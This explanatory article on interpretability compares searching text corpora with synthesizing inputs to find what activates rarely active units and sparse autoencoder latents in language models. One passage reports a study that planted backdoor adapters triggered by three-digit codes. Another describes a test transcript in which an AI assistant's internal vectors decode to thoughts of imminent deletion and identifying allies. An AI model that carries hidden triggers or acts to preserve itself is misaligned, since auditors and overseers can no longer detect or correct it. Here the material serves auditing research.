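# Finding what activates rarely active units in language models: searching text corpora versus synthesizing inputs

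## Rare activations and the two ways to find them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes long lists of numbers for every token in each layer. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how such networks work internally, want to know what these numbers represent. They usually start by picking one number, finding inputs that make it large, and looking at what those inputs share. This works poorly when almost no text makes the number large. Researchers can then either run the model over a large amount of existing text and keep the inputs that produce the highest values, or construct an input that produces a high value, even if no one has ever written it.

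### Units, latents and density

A *unit* is any internal quantity that has one numerical value per token. That value is the unit's *activation* at that token, and the unit is active, or fires, when its activation exceeds zero or some fixed threshold. The most familiar unit is the neuron, a single element of a layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. A model also carries a vector for each token from layer to layer, called the residual stream, which has 5,120 entries in the open model Pythia-12B. A direction, given by any fixed vector of the same length, can also be a unit because its dot product with the residual stream vector is one number per token.

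Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A network can represent more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap a little. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Sparse features interfere less because they are seldom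 active together. One toy network had two dimensions for five features. With dense features, it represented only the two most important; at 80% sparsity, it represented four, as two opposed pairs; at 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. Once features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, a pigeonhole argument that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains in detail.

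A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active directions chosen from many. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d\,f(x)+b_d,$$

where $x$ is the vector of the model's activations at a token, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and at the same time penalizes the sum of the entries of $f(x)$, so that most of them are zero at any given token. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one *latent*, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the latent's direction.

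One of their latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. They also looked for neurons whose top 20 examples included Arabic and found only one, which had a single such example, so someone studying that model neuron by neuron would have seen little sign of the feature.

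The *density* of a unit is the share of tokens in a stated corpus on which it is active. The corpus matters because the Arabic latent, for example, would be far denser in a collection of Cairo newspapers. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) counts a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Most latents are far less dense than that. In one SAE trained by Bricken and colleagues, densities clustered around $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$, or one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. They reported informally that almost all the latents in the denser cluster made sense to a human reader, while almost none in the rarer one did. They suspected that the rarer cluster was an artifact of SAE training, with no counterpart in the model. A long search for what activates a very rare latent may therefore find only noise, because the latent may have no meaning.

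### Why rare units matter

Most units may be rarely active. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah noted that an SAE with 13 million latents had some for San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude, the model under study, also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Since each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, Olah estimated that the model had at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found, each correspondingly rarer in the data. Olah also granted that rare features matter less because they are seldom active.

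That concession is fair for coffee shops, but it is less reassuring for a mechanism that someone has planted or that only unusual circumstances set off. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) planted such mechanisms by training 48 adapters, small sets of extra weights, for the model Qwen3.6-27B. Each adapter makes the model produce certain words after a *trigger*, a specific input pattern that switches on an otherwise inactive behaviour or unit. For 16 of the adapters, the trigger was a three-digit code. For example, a request to authenticate with "SEP code 864" produced "briar rose, sleeping beauty, enchanted kingdom". These 16 adapters fired on 95.3% of new prompts that contained the right code and on 0.1% of prompts with other codes (4.5% when the other code was a near miss).

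An auditor who ran the altered model on a sample of typical text would almost certainly see nothing wrong. An explanation of a unit has the same weakness. If it is based on text where a mechanism never activates, it will omit that mechanism, and nothing in the data will indicate the omission.

### Searching and synthesizing

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces both procedures to the 1950s, when the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation.

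In *corpus search*, a researcher runs the model over existing text, records the unit's activation at every token, and keeps the passages that activate it most, called its *top examples*. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described the image version in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, where the researcher keeps the training or test samples with the highest activation. They noted that someone has to decide how many samples to keep and work out what they have in common, and that often only part of an input is responsible for the activation. Similarly, De Schamphelaere and colleagues cut 10 million tokens of web text into overlapping windows of 64 tokens and kept the windows that scored highest. Corpus search returns real text, and one pass over the corpus can cover thousands of units, but it cannot return anything the corpus lacks.

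*Synthesis* constructs an input to activate the unit, by optimization or by having a language model write it. Erhan and colleagues arrived at it by remarking that they had restricted themselves "needlessly" to existing samples. They looked instead for

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} h(x),$$

the image $x$ of fixed norm $\rho$ that gives the unit its highest activation $h(x)$. Starting from random pixels, they computed how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, moved the image in the direction of increase, rescaled it, and repeated until the activation stopped rising. They called this activation maximization. Text is harder, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a token can only give way to a different token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, search by swapping tokens, and they also penalize *cross-entropy*,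 the average surprise per token, in nats, that a language model assigns to a text. Lower cross-entropy means more fluent text, and without the penalty the search drifts into gibberish.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, argued for constructing inputs even when real ones are plentiful, because the space of images is vast and a finite dataset may lack the informative ones. They added that the training data may be unknown, and that a real photograph of a lawn mower on grass leaves it unclear whether the neuron responds to the mower or the grass. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues also warned that the top nine images, the number usually inspected, may reflect only one of several patterns the unit prefers. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, had shown that such patterns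 can differ greatly: a single "grocery store" neuron responded to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront viewed from the parking lot.

The evidence supports some of these reasons better than others. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) generalized the lawn-mower point, claiming that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. In the experiments of *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, people predicted which of two patches, when covered, would change a unit's activation more. They were right 60% of the time with no images and 67% with synthetic images, but alternatives such as dataset samples helped about as much (66 to 67%).

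Synthesis can also show only one of the patterns that activate a unit. Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images per unit and mostly got the same picture each time, and *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that dataset examples are better at showing variety and the whole range of activation. To synthesize the different kinds of image that activate the grocery store unit, Nguyen and colleagues had to start the optimization from averages of clustered real photographs. Text corpora have a related problem, since researchers studying the language model BERT found that one unit's top examples can suggest different meanings in different corpora. That leaves the simplest reason for synthesis, which is that the dataset may not contain the right input. This reason matters most for rarely active units.

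### Where the activating text might be

How much that reason counts depends on where the activating text is.

The triggering text may be *scarce*, meaning that it appears in the type of corpus searched, but only rarely. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B that responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo". Synthesis showed that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple". People make that typo, so a large enough scrape of the web will contain it, and searching more text of the same kind can work. The neuron itself does not activate especially rarely. A frequently active unit can still have rare triggers, and common phrases may fill its list of top examples long before a rare one appears.

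The text may instead be *missing* from the corpora at hand, even though people or machines produce it in ordinary use. AI agents, for instance, read and write long working records that look little like web pages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took a test transcript in which an AI assistant reads emails about its own scheduled deletion, and extracted the model's internal vectors at the first and second colons of a timestamp. A language model they had trained to turn such vectors into text produced text about "the threat of imminent deletion" from the first vector and about identifying allies from the second. They did not report searching a corpus for these vectors, so the example illustrates missing text but does not prove that search would fail. Still, another billion tokens of web pages might help less than a modest collection of agent transcripts.

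The activating text may also lie *outside natural text*, where only synthesis is likely to produce it. The Pythia neuron reached an activation of 7.43 on a prompt ending in "example f.ie.", which Thompson and colleagues read as an attack on circuitry that responds to both "example" and "i.e." The prompt's cross-entropy is 8.02 nats, while passages of the same length from the Pile, the public text collection on which Pythia was trained, average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Fluency is an imperfect guide to whether a prompt is natural text, though. Thompson and colleagues also counted a prompt ending in "(ie example, if" as adversarial, even though it scored 3.81 nats, about as fluent as ordinary text.

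A search that finds nothing could mean any of these cases, or that the latent has no meaning. Which case applies also depends on which texts the researcher has collected. Missing text becomes scarce text once someone adds the right corpus, and strings that nobody would write in earnest appear in the logs of systems under attack.

### Any activation or the highest activation

People who compare search with synthesis often don't distinguish between two goals. One is to find any input $x$ on which the unit's activation $a(x)$, defined as its maximum over the tokens of $x$, exceeds the threshold $\tau$ for being active. The other is to find the input that maximizes $a(x)$.

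Whether synthesis or search does better can depend on whether the goal is to activate a unit at all or to find its strongest activation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had their text-writing model write several texts for each of 512 SAE latents. The best of eight texts activated the latent 89% of the time, but it beat the highest activation in 10 million tokens of corpus text only 31% of the time. Among the rarest quarter of the latents, the best of eight activated the latent 62% of the time, and the median peak was only 0.23 of the corpus peak.

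An auditor who wants to know whether a mechanism can switch on at all needs to meet only the first goal, provided the activation is strong enough to be informative. Over 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation that Thompson and colleagues reached on the "example" neuron varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Below about 5, the neuron responds to many unrelated things, so a run that reached only 2.4 revealed almost nothing about it.

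The second goal suits someone who needs to know how strongly a unit can activate, for instance to set an alarm threshold. Both procedures give only a lower bound on the true maximum, because a corpus search finds the highest activation in its corpus and an optimizer finds the highest activation it happened to reach.

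## Searching a corpus for the strongest activations

To search a corpus, a researcher chooses the text, cuts it into pieces, and runs the model over them once, keeping a list of each unit's highest activations. The researcher then removes near-duplicates and adds examples that activate the unit less strongly. A rarely active unit can be missed at any of these steps, usually with no sign in the results.

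### Choosing the text

A unit that never activates on one corpus may activate on another. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a pipeline that collects passages that activate SAE latents and uses a language model to explain the latents. They ran Google's open model Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of web text, and recorded the activations of SAEs with 131,000 latents per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's latents never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. On the Pile, which they considered closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never activated.

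The same thing happens in much smaller searches. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of four corpora and sampled 300 candidate latents from an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M. Of these latents, 258 had at least one activating example in the Pile, and 215 had at least one in Wikipedia.

Web text is also a poor substitute for conversation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, including the chat models. They fine-tuned the SAEs for the chat models on user prompts from two open datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, together with the Gemma models' own responses. A search for what activates these latents should include similar text. But most chat data is very unlike the transcripts of agents that read files and call tools for hours,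 so adding chat to the corpus would still leave that kind of text poorly covered.

### Choosing the context length

The model processes the corpus in pieces of fixed length, and at each token it can use only earlier tokens from the same piece. In a piece of 256 tokens, the average token has about 128 tokens before it. A unit that needs more preceding text than a piece can hold will not activate, however many pieces the search covers. When Paulo and colleagues lengthened the pieces from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, the share of latents that never activated fell from 15% to 5%.

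Many public searches use shorter pieces than that. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes a dashboard of examples and statistics for each latent, lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for one Gemma 2 SAE but built the dashboard from 128-token prompts. It also used 128-token prompts for a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that reconstructs what a layer computes) trained on the model Qwen3-4B, whose listed context size is 8,192 tokens. Some SAEs were themselves trained on short contexts. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used 64-token contexts in all its experiments, including those on GPT-4.

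How much it matters that the text is cut into short pieces depends on the unit. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local latents, which activate sharply on single tokens, from global ones, whose activation can spread over a whole paragraph, such as one that detects French. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and colleagues developed their pipeline, tried a quick test for latents that ignore context altogether. It put an activating token among 19 random ones and checked whether the latent still activated. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the latents in early layers did. Short pieces are enough for these latents, so a researcher could save the long contexts for the others.

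The length of the excerpt shown to the reader also matters. Paulo and colleagues ran the model on 256 tokens but showed their explainer model only 32, and they expected the pipeline to do poorly on latents active over longer contexts. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, an automated explanation method, shows 24 tokens around the peak. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) shows up to 18 on either side. If a latent depends on a heading 200 tokens back, the search will find passages that activate it, but the displayed excerpts may seem to have nothing in common. In a model that processes text from left to right, the tokens after the peak can't have contributed to the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows only the peak token and up to 32 tokens before it, so all the displayed text could have contributed.

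### Keeping the list

An SAE with 262,000 latents produces 262,000 activations at every token, and few researchers would want to store them all. The program can instead keep a running list of the top $k$ examples for each latent. For each piece of text, it finds the latent's highest activation, which replaces the lowest entry on the list if it is higher. With $k=64$, the lists hold about 17 million entries in total, whether the corpus has a million tokens or a trillion. Taking one value per piece also stops a global latent from filling its list with neighbouring tokens from a single paragraph.

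Special tokens need separate treatment because a unit that activates on a marker such as the start of a text would otherwise have a top example in every piece of the corpus. Paulo and colleagues begin each piece with a start marker, and for the Gemma models they discarded activations at that marker because the SAEs had not been trained on it. McDougall and colleagues likewise excluded padding, start and end markers when they measured density.

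Duplicates cause a similar problem. A licence notice copied across thousands of web pages often produces nearly the same activation each time, and exactly the same activation when the preceding text in the piece is also identical. If those activations are the highest in the corpus, copies of the notice fill the list. *SAEVerbalizer* takes examples stored by Neuronpedia, ranks them by activation, treats snippets that differ only in capital letters or spacing as identical, and keeps up to 12 unique examples. This rule would still keep two notices that differ in the year, so a stricter search would also compare how many words the snippets share.

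If the program removes duplicates only after the search, a list of 64 passages may shrink to three, and the passages that should have replaced the duplicates will already have been discarded. To avoid this, the program must either check each passage for duplication before adding it or keep a much longer list than the researcher intends to read.

### Sampling below the top

The top examples show only a unit's strongest responses, which may not be typical. Someone who read only the top examples of the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B would miss the unrelated things it responds to below an activation of about 5, and would think it far more specialized than it is. The top examples may also lack a common theme. Thompson and colleagues examined another neuron, in layer 3, that responded even at its highest activations to words such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list markers such as "1:", and to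 "depending".

EleutherAI tested how the choice of examples affects explanations of a latent. A language model wrote explanations from the latent's top 10, 20 or 40 examples, from a random sample of everything that activated it, or from a mixture. For GPT-2, explanations from the top examples alone scored worse. The score measured how well a second model could use the explanation to recognize activating passages. Those passages came evenly from all ten deciles of activation, which EleutherAI acknowledged favored explanations based on the whole range. Weak activations were also harder to explain, and some may be interference from other features rather than part of what the latent represents.

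Paulo and colleagues found that explanations from the top examples were concise and accurate about those examples but missed the rest of the distribution, while explanations from samples of every decile were sometimes too broad to be useful. A common compromise is to combine top examples with samples from across the distribution. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations.

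Chance also affects which moderately activating examples a researcher sees. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated their evaluations with different random draws of activating examples from the same corpus. For one score, which measures whether high activations are exclusive to the concept in the explanation, the draw accounted for 67% of the variance in one model and 62% in the other. They treat these figures as approximate, and their samples of 320,000 tokens gave many latents few examples to draw from. Still, it would be unwise to trust an explanation based on a single draw.

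The rarest units may have too few active tokens to sample. A latent that is active on one token in a million will have about ten active tokens in a corpus of 10 million tokens. All ten would be top examples, and dividing them into quartiles would tell the researcher little about how the unit behaves.

### What one pass costs

Running a model over text takes about

$$C \approx 2PN$$

arithmetic operations, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of tokens. The factor of two arises because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 2 billion parameters and a corpus of 1 billion tokens need $2\times(2\times10^{9})\times10^{9}=4\times10^{18}$ operations. At $10^{14}$ operations per second, a reasonable sustained rate for one data-centre chip, the pass takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.

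That one pass serves every unit the researcher records. Neurons require no extra computation, because the model computes their activations anyway, but SAE latents do. If the model's vectors have 2,000 entries, an SAE with 16,000 latents adds about $6.4\times10^{7}$ operations per token, less than 2% of the $4\times10^{9}$ that the model itself needs. An SAE with a million latents, the largest size in Gemma Scope 2, would double the total. Long contexts also require more computation than the formula gives, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones.

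Writing explanations is a separate expense that grows with the number of units. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues estimated this cost at $200 per million latents.

The arrangement works badly for a unit that someone defines after the pass has finished. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) points out that thousands of SAE latents can share the compute for one search, but that the compute becomes prohibitive for directions found in other ways or for combinations of units. Searching for one new direction takes as much compute as searching for a whole SAE's latents, unless someone has stored the model's vectors.

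### How much text current tools search

The table lists the settings of several Neuronpedia dashboards and two explanation pipelines. The last column uses the formula with $10^{14}$ operations per second and excludes the SAE's computation.

| Search | Model | Corpus | Tokens | Context | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Four corpora, including the Pile and Wikipedia | 0.32 million each | 32 | 1 minute each |
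| Neuronpedia, transcoder | Qwen3-4B | The Pile | 2.1 million | 128 | 3 minutes |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | The Pile | 3.1 million | 128 | 9 minutes |
| Neuronpedia, Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | 3.1 million | 128 | 8 minutes |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | RedPajama-v2 | 10 million | 256 | 30 minutes |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 27B, base | The Pile | 101 million | 256 | 15 hours |
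| Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 27B, chat | LMSYS and OpenAssistant conversations | 122 million | 512 | 18 hours |

The older dashboards use very little text. Three million tokens is perhaps thirty novels, and the Qwen dashboard uses even less for a transcoder with 163,840 latents. The Gemma Scope 2 dashboards search more than 30 times as much text as their predecessors, in longer pieces, and one of them uses conversations. Some recent pipelines still use far less. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, bases its explanations on about 500,000 tokens. That is enough to compare fairly common latents, but a rare latent will hardly activate on it.

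Larger searches are practical. Thompson and colleagues took the 64 examples with the highest activations from 500 million tokens of the Pile. By the formula, searching that much text with Pythia-12B would take about 33 hours.

The size of the corpus also affects which latents an average can include. McDougall and colleagues measured density, or how often each latent activates, on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 51 million tokens) and found that less frequent latents tended to have better explanations. This finding cannot cover latents that never activated in the text, because an automated explainer has no examples of them.

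Because these settings matter so much, van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus's name, size and domain; how many activating examples they used and how they selected them; the number of random draws; the explainer model; and at least one measure of stability. Without the corpus's name and size, a reader can't tell whether a list of top examples comes from half a million tokens or half a billion.

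### Searching more text for the same money

The simplest way to reduce the amount of text searched is to choose text where the unit is likely to be active. For the Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues described, Arabic makes up 81% of the active tokens but only 0.13% of the training mixture, so the latent is active about 620 times as often in Arabic text as in the mixture as a whole. A million tokens of Arabic should therefore contain about as many of its activations as 620 million tokens of the mixture. But the researcher must already suspect Arabic, and an Arabic corpus will never show the 19% of the latent's active tokens that are not Arabic, so a targeted search should supplement a general one.

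Some direct evidence supports this approach. When Paulo and colleagues switched to the Pile, the share of latents that never activated fell from 15% to 1%, which shows that a better-matched corpus can activate many more latents. However, they matched the corpus to the training data of a whole SAE, and choosing a corpus for one particular latent could work better or worse.

Retrieval automates the choice of passages. A small embedding model turns every passage in a large corpus into a vector that reflects its meaning. The researcher finds the passages closest to a known example, or to a written explanation, and runs the large model only on those. Even a crude selection can help. If the selected 1% of the corpus held 80% of the activating passages, running the large model on it would find activating passages 80 times faster than running it on random text.

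How much computation this saves depends on the size of the model under study. An embedding model with 400 million parameters needs a fifth as many operations per token as a model with 2 billion, so embedding a new corpus for a single search of the 2-billion-parameter model reduces computation by at most a factor of five. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the limit is about 68. Later searches of other models can reuse the same embeddings.

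Researchers have tested parts of the retrieval approach more than they have tested retrieval as a way to find activating text. Paulo and colleagues used a 400-million-parameter embedding model to rank activating passages above non-activating ones by their similarity to an explanation, and a 7-billion-parameter model did not do significantly better. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes a related score that uses the activating examples directly. Both methods were meant to score latents, using activations that had already been collected. EleutherAI listed finding sentences with similar embeddings among the ideas it had not tried. Retrieval is also poorly suited to rare units because it needs a first example or a good guess at what activates them. Similarity of meaning may also be the wrong criterion, since the meaning of "for example" doesn't help find the misspelling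 "exmaple".

A third option is to reuse a search that someone else has already run. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million latents by the meaning of their explanations, or by running their own text through a model to see which latents respond most. Its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, describes tools for exporting activations and explanations for others to load. *SAEVerbalizer* took its examples from such an export.

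Storing the model's vectors would also allow searches for units that nobody has defined yet. At two bytes per entry, a residual stream vector from Pythia-12B takes up about 10 kilobytes, so a billion tokens would fill about 10 terabytes for each layer. Scoring a new direction would take one dot product per token, over two million times less arithmetic than running the model again, and the result would match a fresh search apart from rounding. Reading the disks would probably take longer than the calculation. Published tests of an index like this are hard to find, so its practical value can only be estimated from calculations like these.

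A stored list of top examples can miss a latent's strongest activations because it covers only the text that was searched. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia's explanation linked to web development instructions. Texts written from that explanation did not activate the latent, while texts about the Dart programming language activated it more strongly than Neuronpedia's highest stored example. The paper also describes a second latent that activated above its stored maximum. These two cases were selected, so they don't show how often stored maxima are too low, but a researcher who relies on a stored list should check how much text was searched to produce it.

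## Checking whether a unit's apparent meaning survives a change of corpus

The theme in a unit's top examples may come from the corpus rather than the unit, so a list can mislead even when it is long, free of duplicates and clearly about one thing. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four corpora for the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. A neuron's top sentences within one corpus usually had an obvious theme, but the theme was often different in another corpus.

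### Neuron 221

Their main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant. Among passages from Wikipedia, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who searched only one of these corpora would have found a convincing explanation of the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

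BERT places a marker at the start of every input, and researchers often use the marker's 768-entry final-layer vector as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed this vector for 624,712 sentences: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They treated each entry of the vector as a neuron, and they also scored the sentences along random directions by taking the dot product of each direction with the vector. Each unit therefore has one value per sentence instead of one per token.

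Two annotators then looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern, which could be a topic, a phrase or a formal feature such as equal length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences had been selected using a neuron, a random direction or chance.

| What selected the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
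|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, counting equivalent descriptions once. The sample was small. Going by the published counts, only five of the 25 neuron sets came from Quora, so at most five neurons can have been annotated on all four corpora. A single set could also contain more than one pattern, so an extra pattern does not necessarily reflect a change of corpus.

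### Why the themes change

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora, whose sentence vectors occupy separate regions of BERT's embedding space. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the four corpora formed distinct clusters, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus and may have nothing in common.

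They also compared how strongly the top ten sentences from different corpora activated each neuron. For 38% of the combinations of a neuron and two corpora, the two ranges of activation overlapped. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus must have activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other. If the two corpora had been pooled, the top ten sentences would all have come from the first corpus, and the theme found in the second would not have appeared.

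Separate regions explain why the themes differ, but not why themes appear at all. The paper's explanation for that is local clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences at the far end of any direction may be neighbours. To test this, the researchers made one histogram of the dot products between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours, and another of the dot products among the top sentences. They then divided the area the two histograms share by the total area they cover, which gives a score of 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The score averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004). However, both scores are very low, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level within either of the two Wikipedia corpora. Local clustering probably contributes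 to the patterns, but this is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that it is their main cause.

The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences, which suggests that it did not depend on a few strange ones. Such sentences were still common among the top examples. The most distant 1% of Quora sentences supplied 48% of the top examples in that corpus, and one Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons.

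The annotators were also a source of error. One of the six reported 1.6 patterns per set, while another reported 0.56. The annotators probably saw some patterns that weren't there, but that can't explain the gap between 80% and 14%, because they did not know which sets were which.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A *global* concept has a direction along which sentences with the concept become steadily more common, whatever the starting sentence. A *dataset-level* concept also has a direction, but it is meaningful only in the region where one corpus lies. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no such direction.

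To look for concepts with a direction, the researchers used word frequency as a stand-in. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into fifths, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. They tested the 915 words that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. Five unrelated counts would be in rising or falling order with probability $2/5!$, or 1.7%. Within a single corpus, between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron–word pairs had a steady trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four corpora.

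The 1.7% chance rate applies to one corpus, so that last figure is higher than expected by chance. If trends in the four corpora were independent, multiplying the four observed rates would give about 0.5% of pairs with a trend in all four. The gap is larger when the trend must also have the same sign. About 0.8% of pairs rose in every corpus and another 0.8% fell in every corpus, while the same multiplication gives roughly 0.03% for each. Global directions therefore exist in BERT, but a trend found in one corpus had only a 6 to 8% chance of appearing in all four. The words with the most trends were mainly common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", along with quotation marks, so the trends that carry over may reflect grammar and punctuation more than topics.

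### How far the result reaches

The evidence comes from one eight-year-old model, and almost entirely from its last layer. The researchers looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and thought the illusion occurred there too. They used one summary vector per sentence, without fine-tuning the model, and recommended repeating the work on vectors for individual tokens.

BERT's neurons are also always active, unlike the sparse latents that matter most here. Neuron 221 has some value for every sentence, so a search returns ten top sentences even from a corpus with nothing relevant in it, and local clustering may give those ten a theme. A sparse latent is exactly zero on most tokens, so if a corpus lacks what the latent responds to, the search should return nothing, or a few activations that are easy to recognize as weak. Changing the corpus is therefore more likely to leave a rarely active latent with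 no strong examples than to suggest a convincing second meaning.

The random directions had patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear theme among a unit's top examples is not evidence that the model uses the unit for anything. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the changes in apparent meaning between corpora to subtle polysemanticity. That explanation also fits the random directions, since each one overlaps slightly with many features and is therefore a mixture of them.

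Some units may be more consistent across corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons tied to predicting one particular next token and argued that such neurons should behave alike in any context. It also checked that each set of top prompts came from at least two of the smaller datasets that make up the Pile. This check rules out a theme that belongs to only one dataset, but it would miss a second meaning whose activations are too weak to enter a combined list.

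### What happens with SAE latents

SAE latents are supposed to be less polysemantic than neurons, but some still combine unrelated meanings. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes one latent that responds to both baked cookies and browser cookies, and another that responds to both sudden, brief events and Adobe Flash. Searching only recipes would make the first look like a food latent, while searching only privacy policies would make it look like a web-tracking latent.

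How often this happens is less clear. Van der Ben and colleagues explained the same latents separately using the Pile, C4 (a cleaned collection of web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code, and scored each explanation on the corpus it came from. Of the 258 latents from the Pythia-160M SAE that were active in at least one corpus, 190 were active in all four. For the larger model Apertus-8B, 189 of 264 were active in all four.

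They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. This share, the intraclass correlation, is 1 if every latent keeps its score when conditions change. If it is near 0, a latent's score under one condition is almost no help in predicting its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues count anything under 0.5 as poor.

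| Score | What the scoring model does | New corpus: Pythia, Apertus | New draw from the same corpus: Pythia, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the latent activates | 0.03, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that activate it | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked tokens are the activating ones | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.35, 0.16 |
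| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the explained concept | 0.12, 0.11 | −0.01, −0.08 |

The scores hardly carry over from one corpus to another, but simulation and purity scores carry over no better between two draws from the same corpus. The Pile and C4 are both largely general web text, yet the ten latents with the best simulation scores on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict. One latent's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across five draws, even though its explanations were nearly identical. Much of the apparent effect of the corpus, which resembles the BERT result, is therefore noise in the scoring. The comparison is imperfect because the corpus test used each latent's top ten passages, while the redraws took ten at random from the top 100. Even so, a lower score on a second corpus doesn't establish that a latent means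 something else there.

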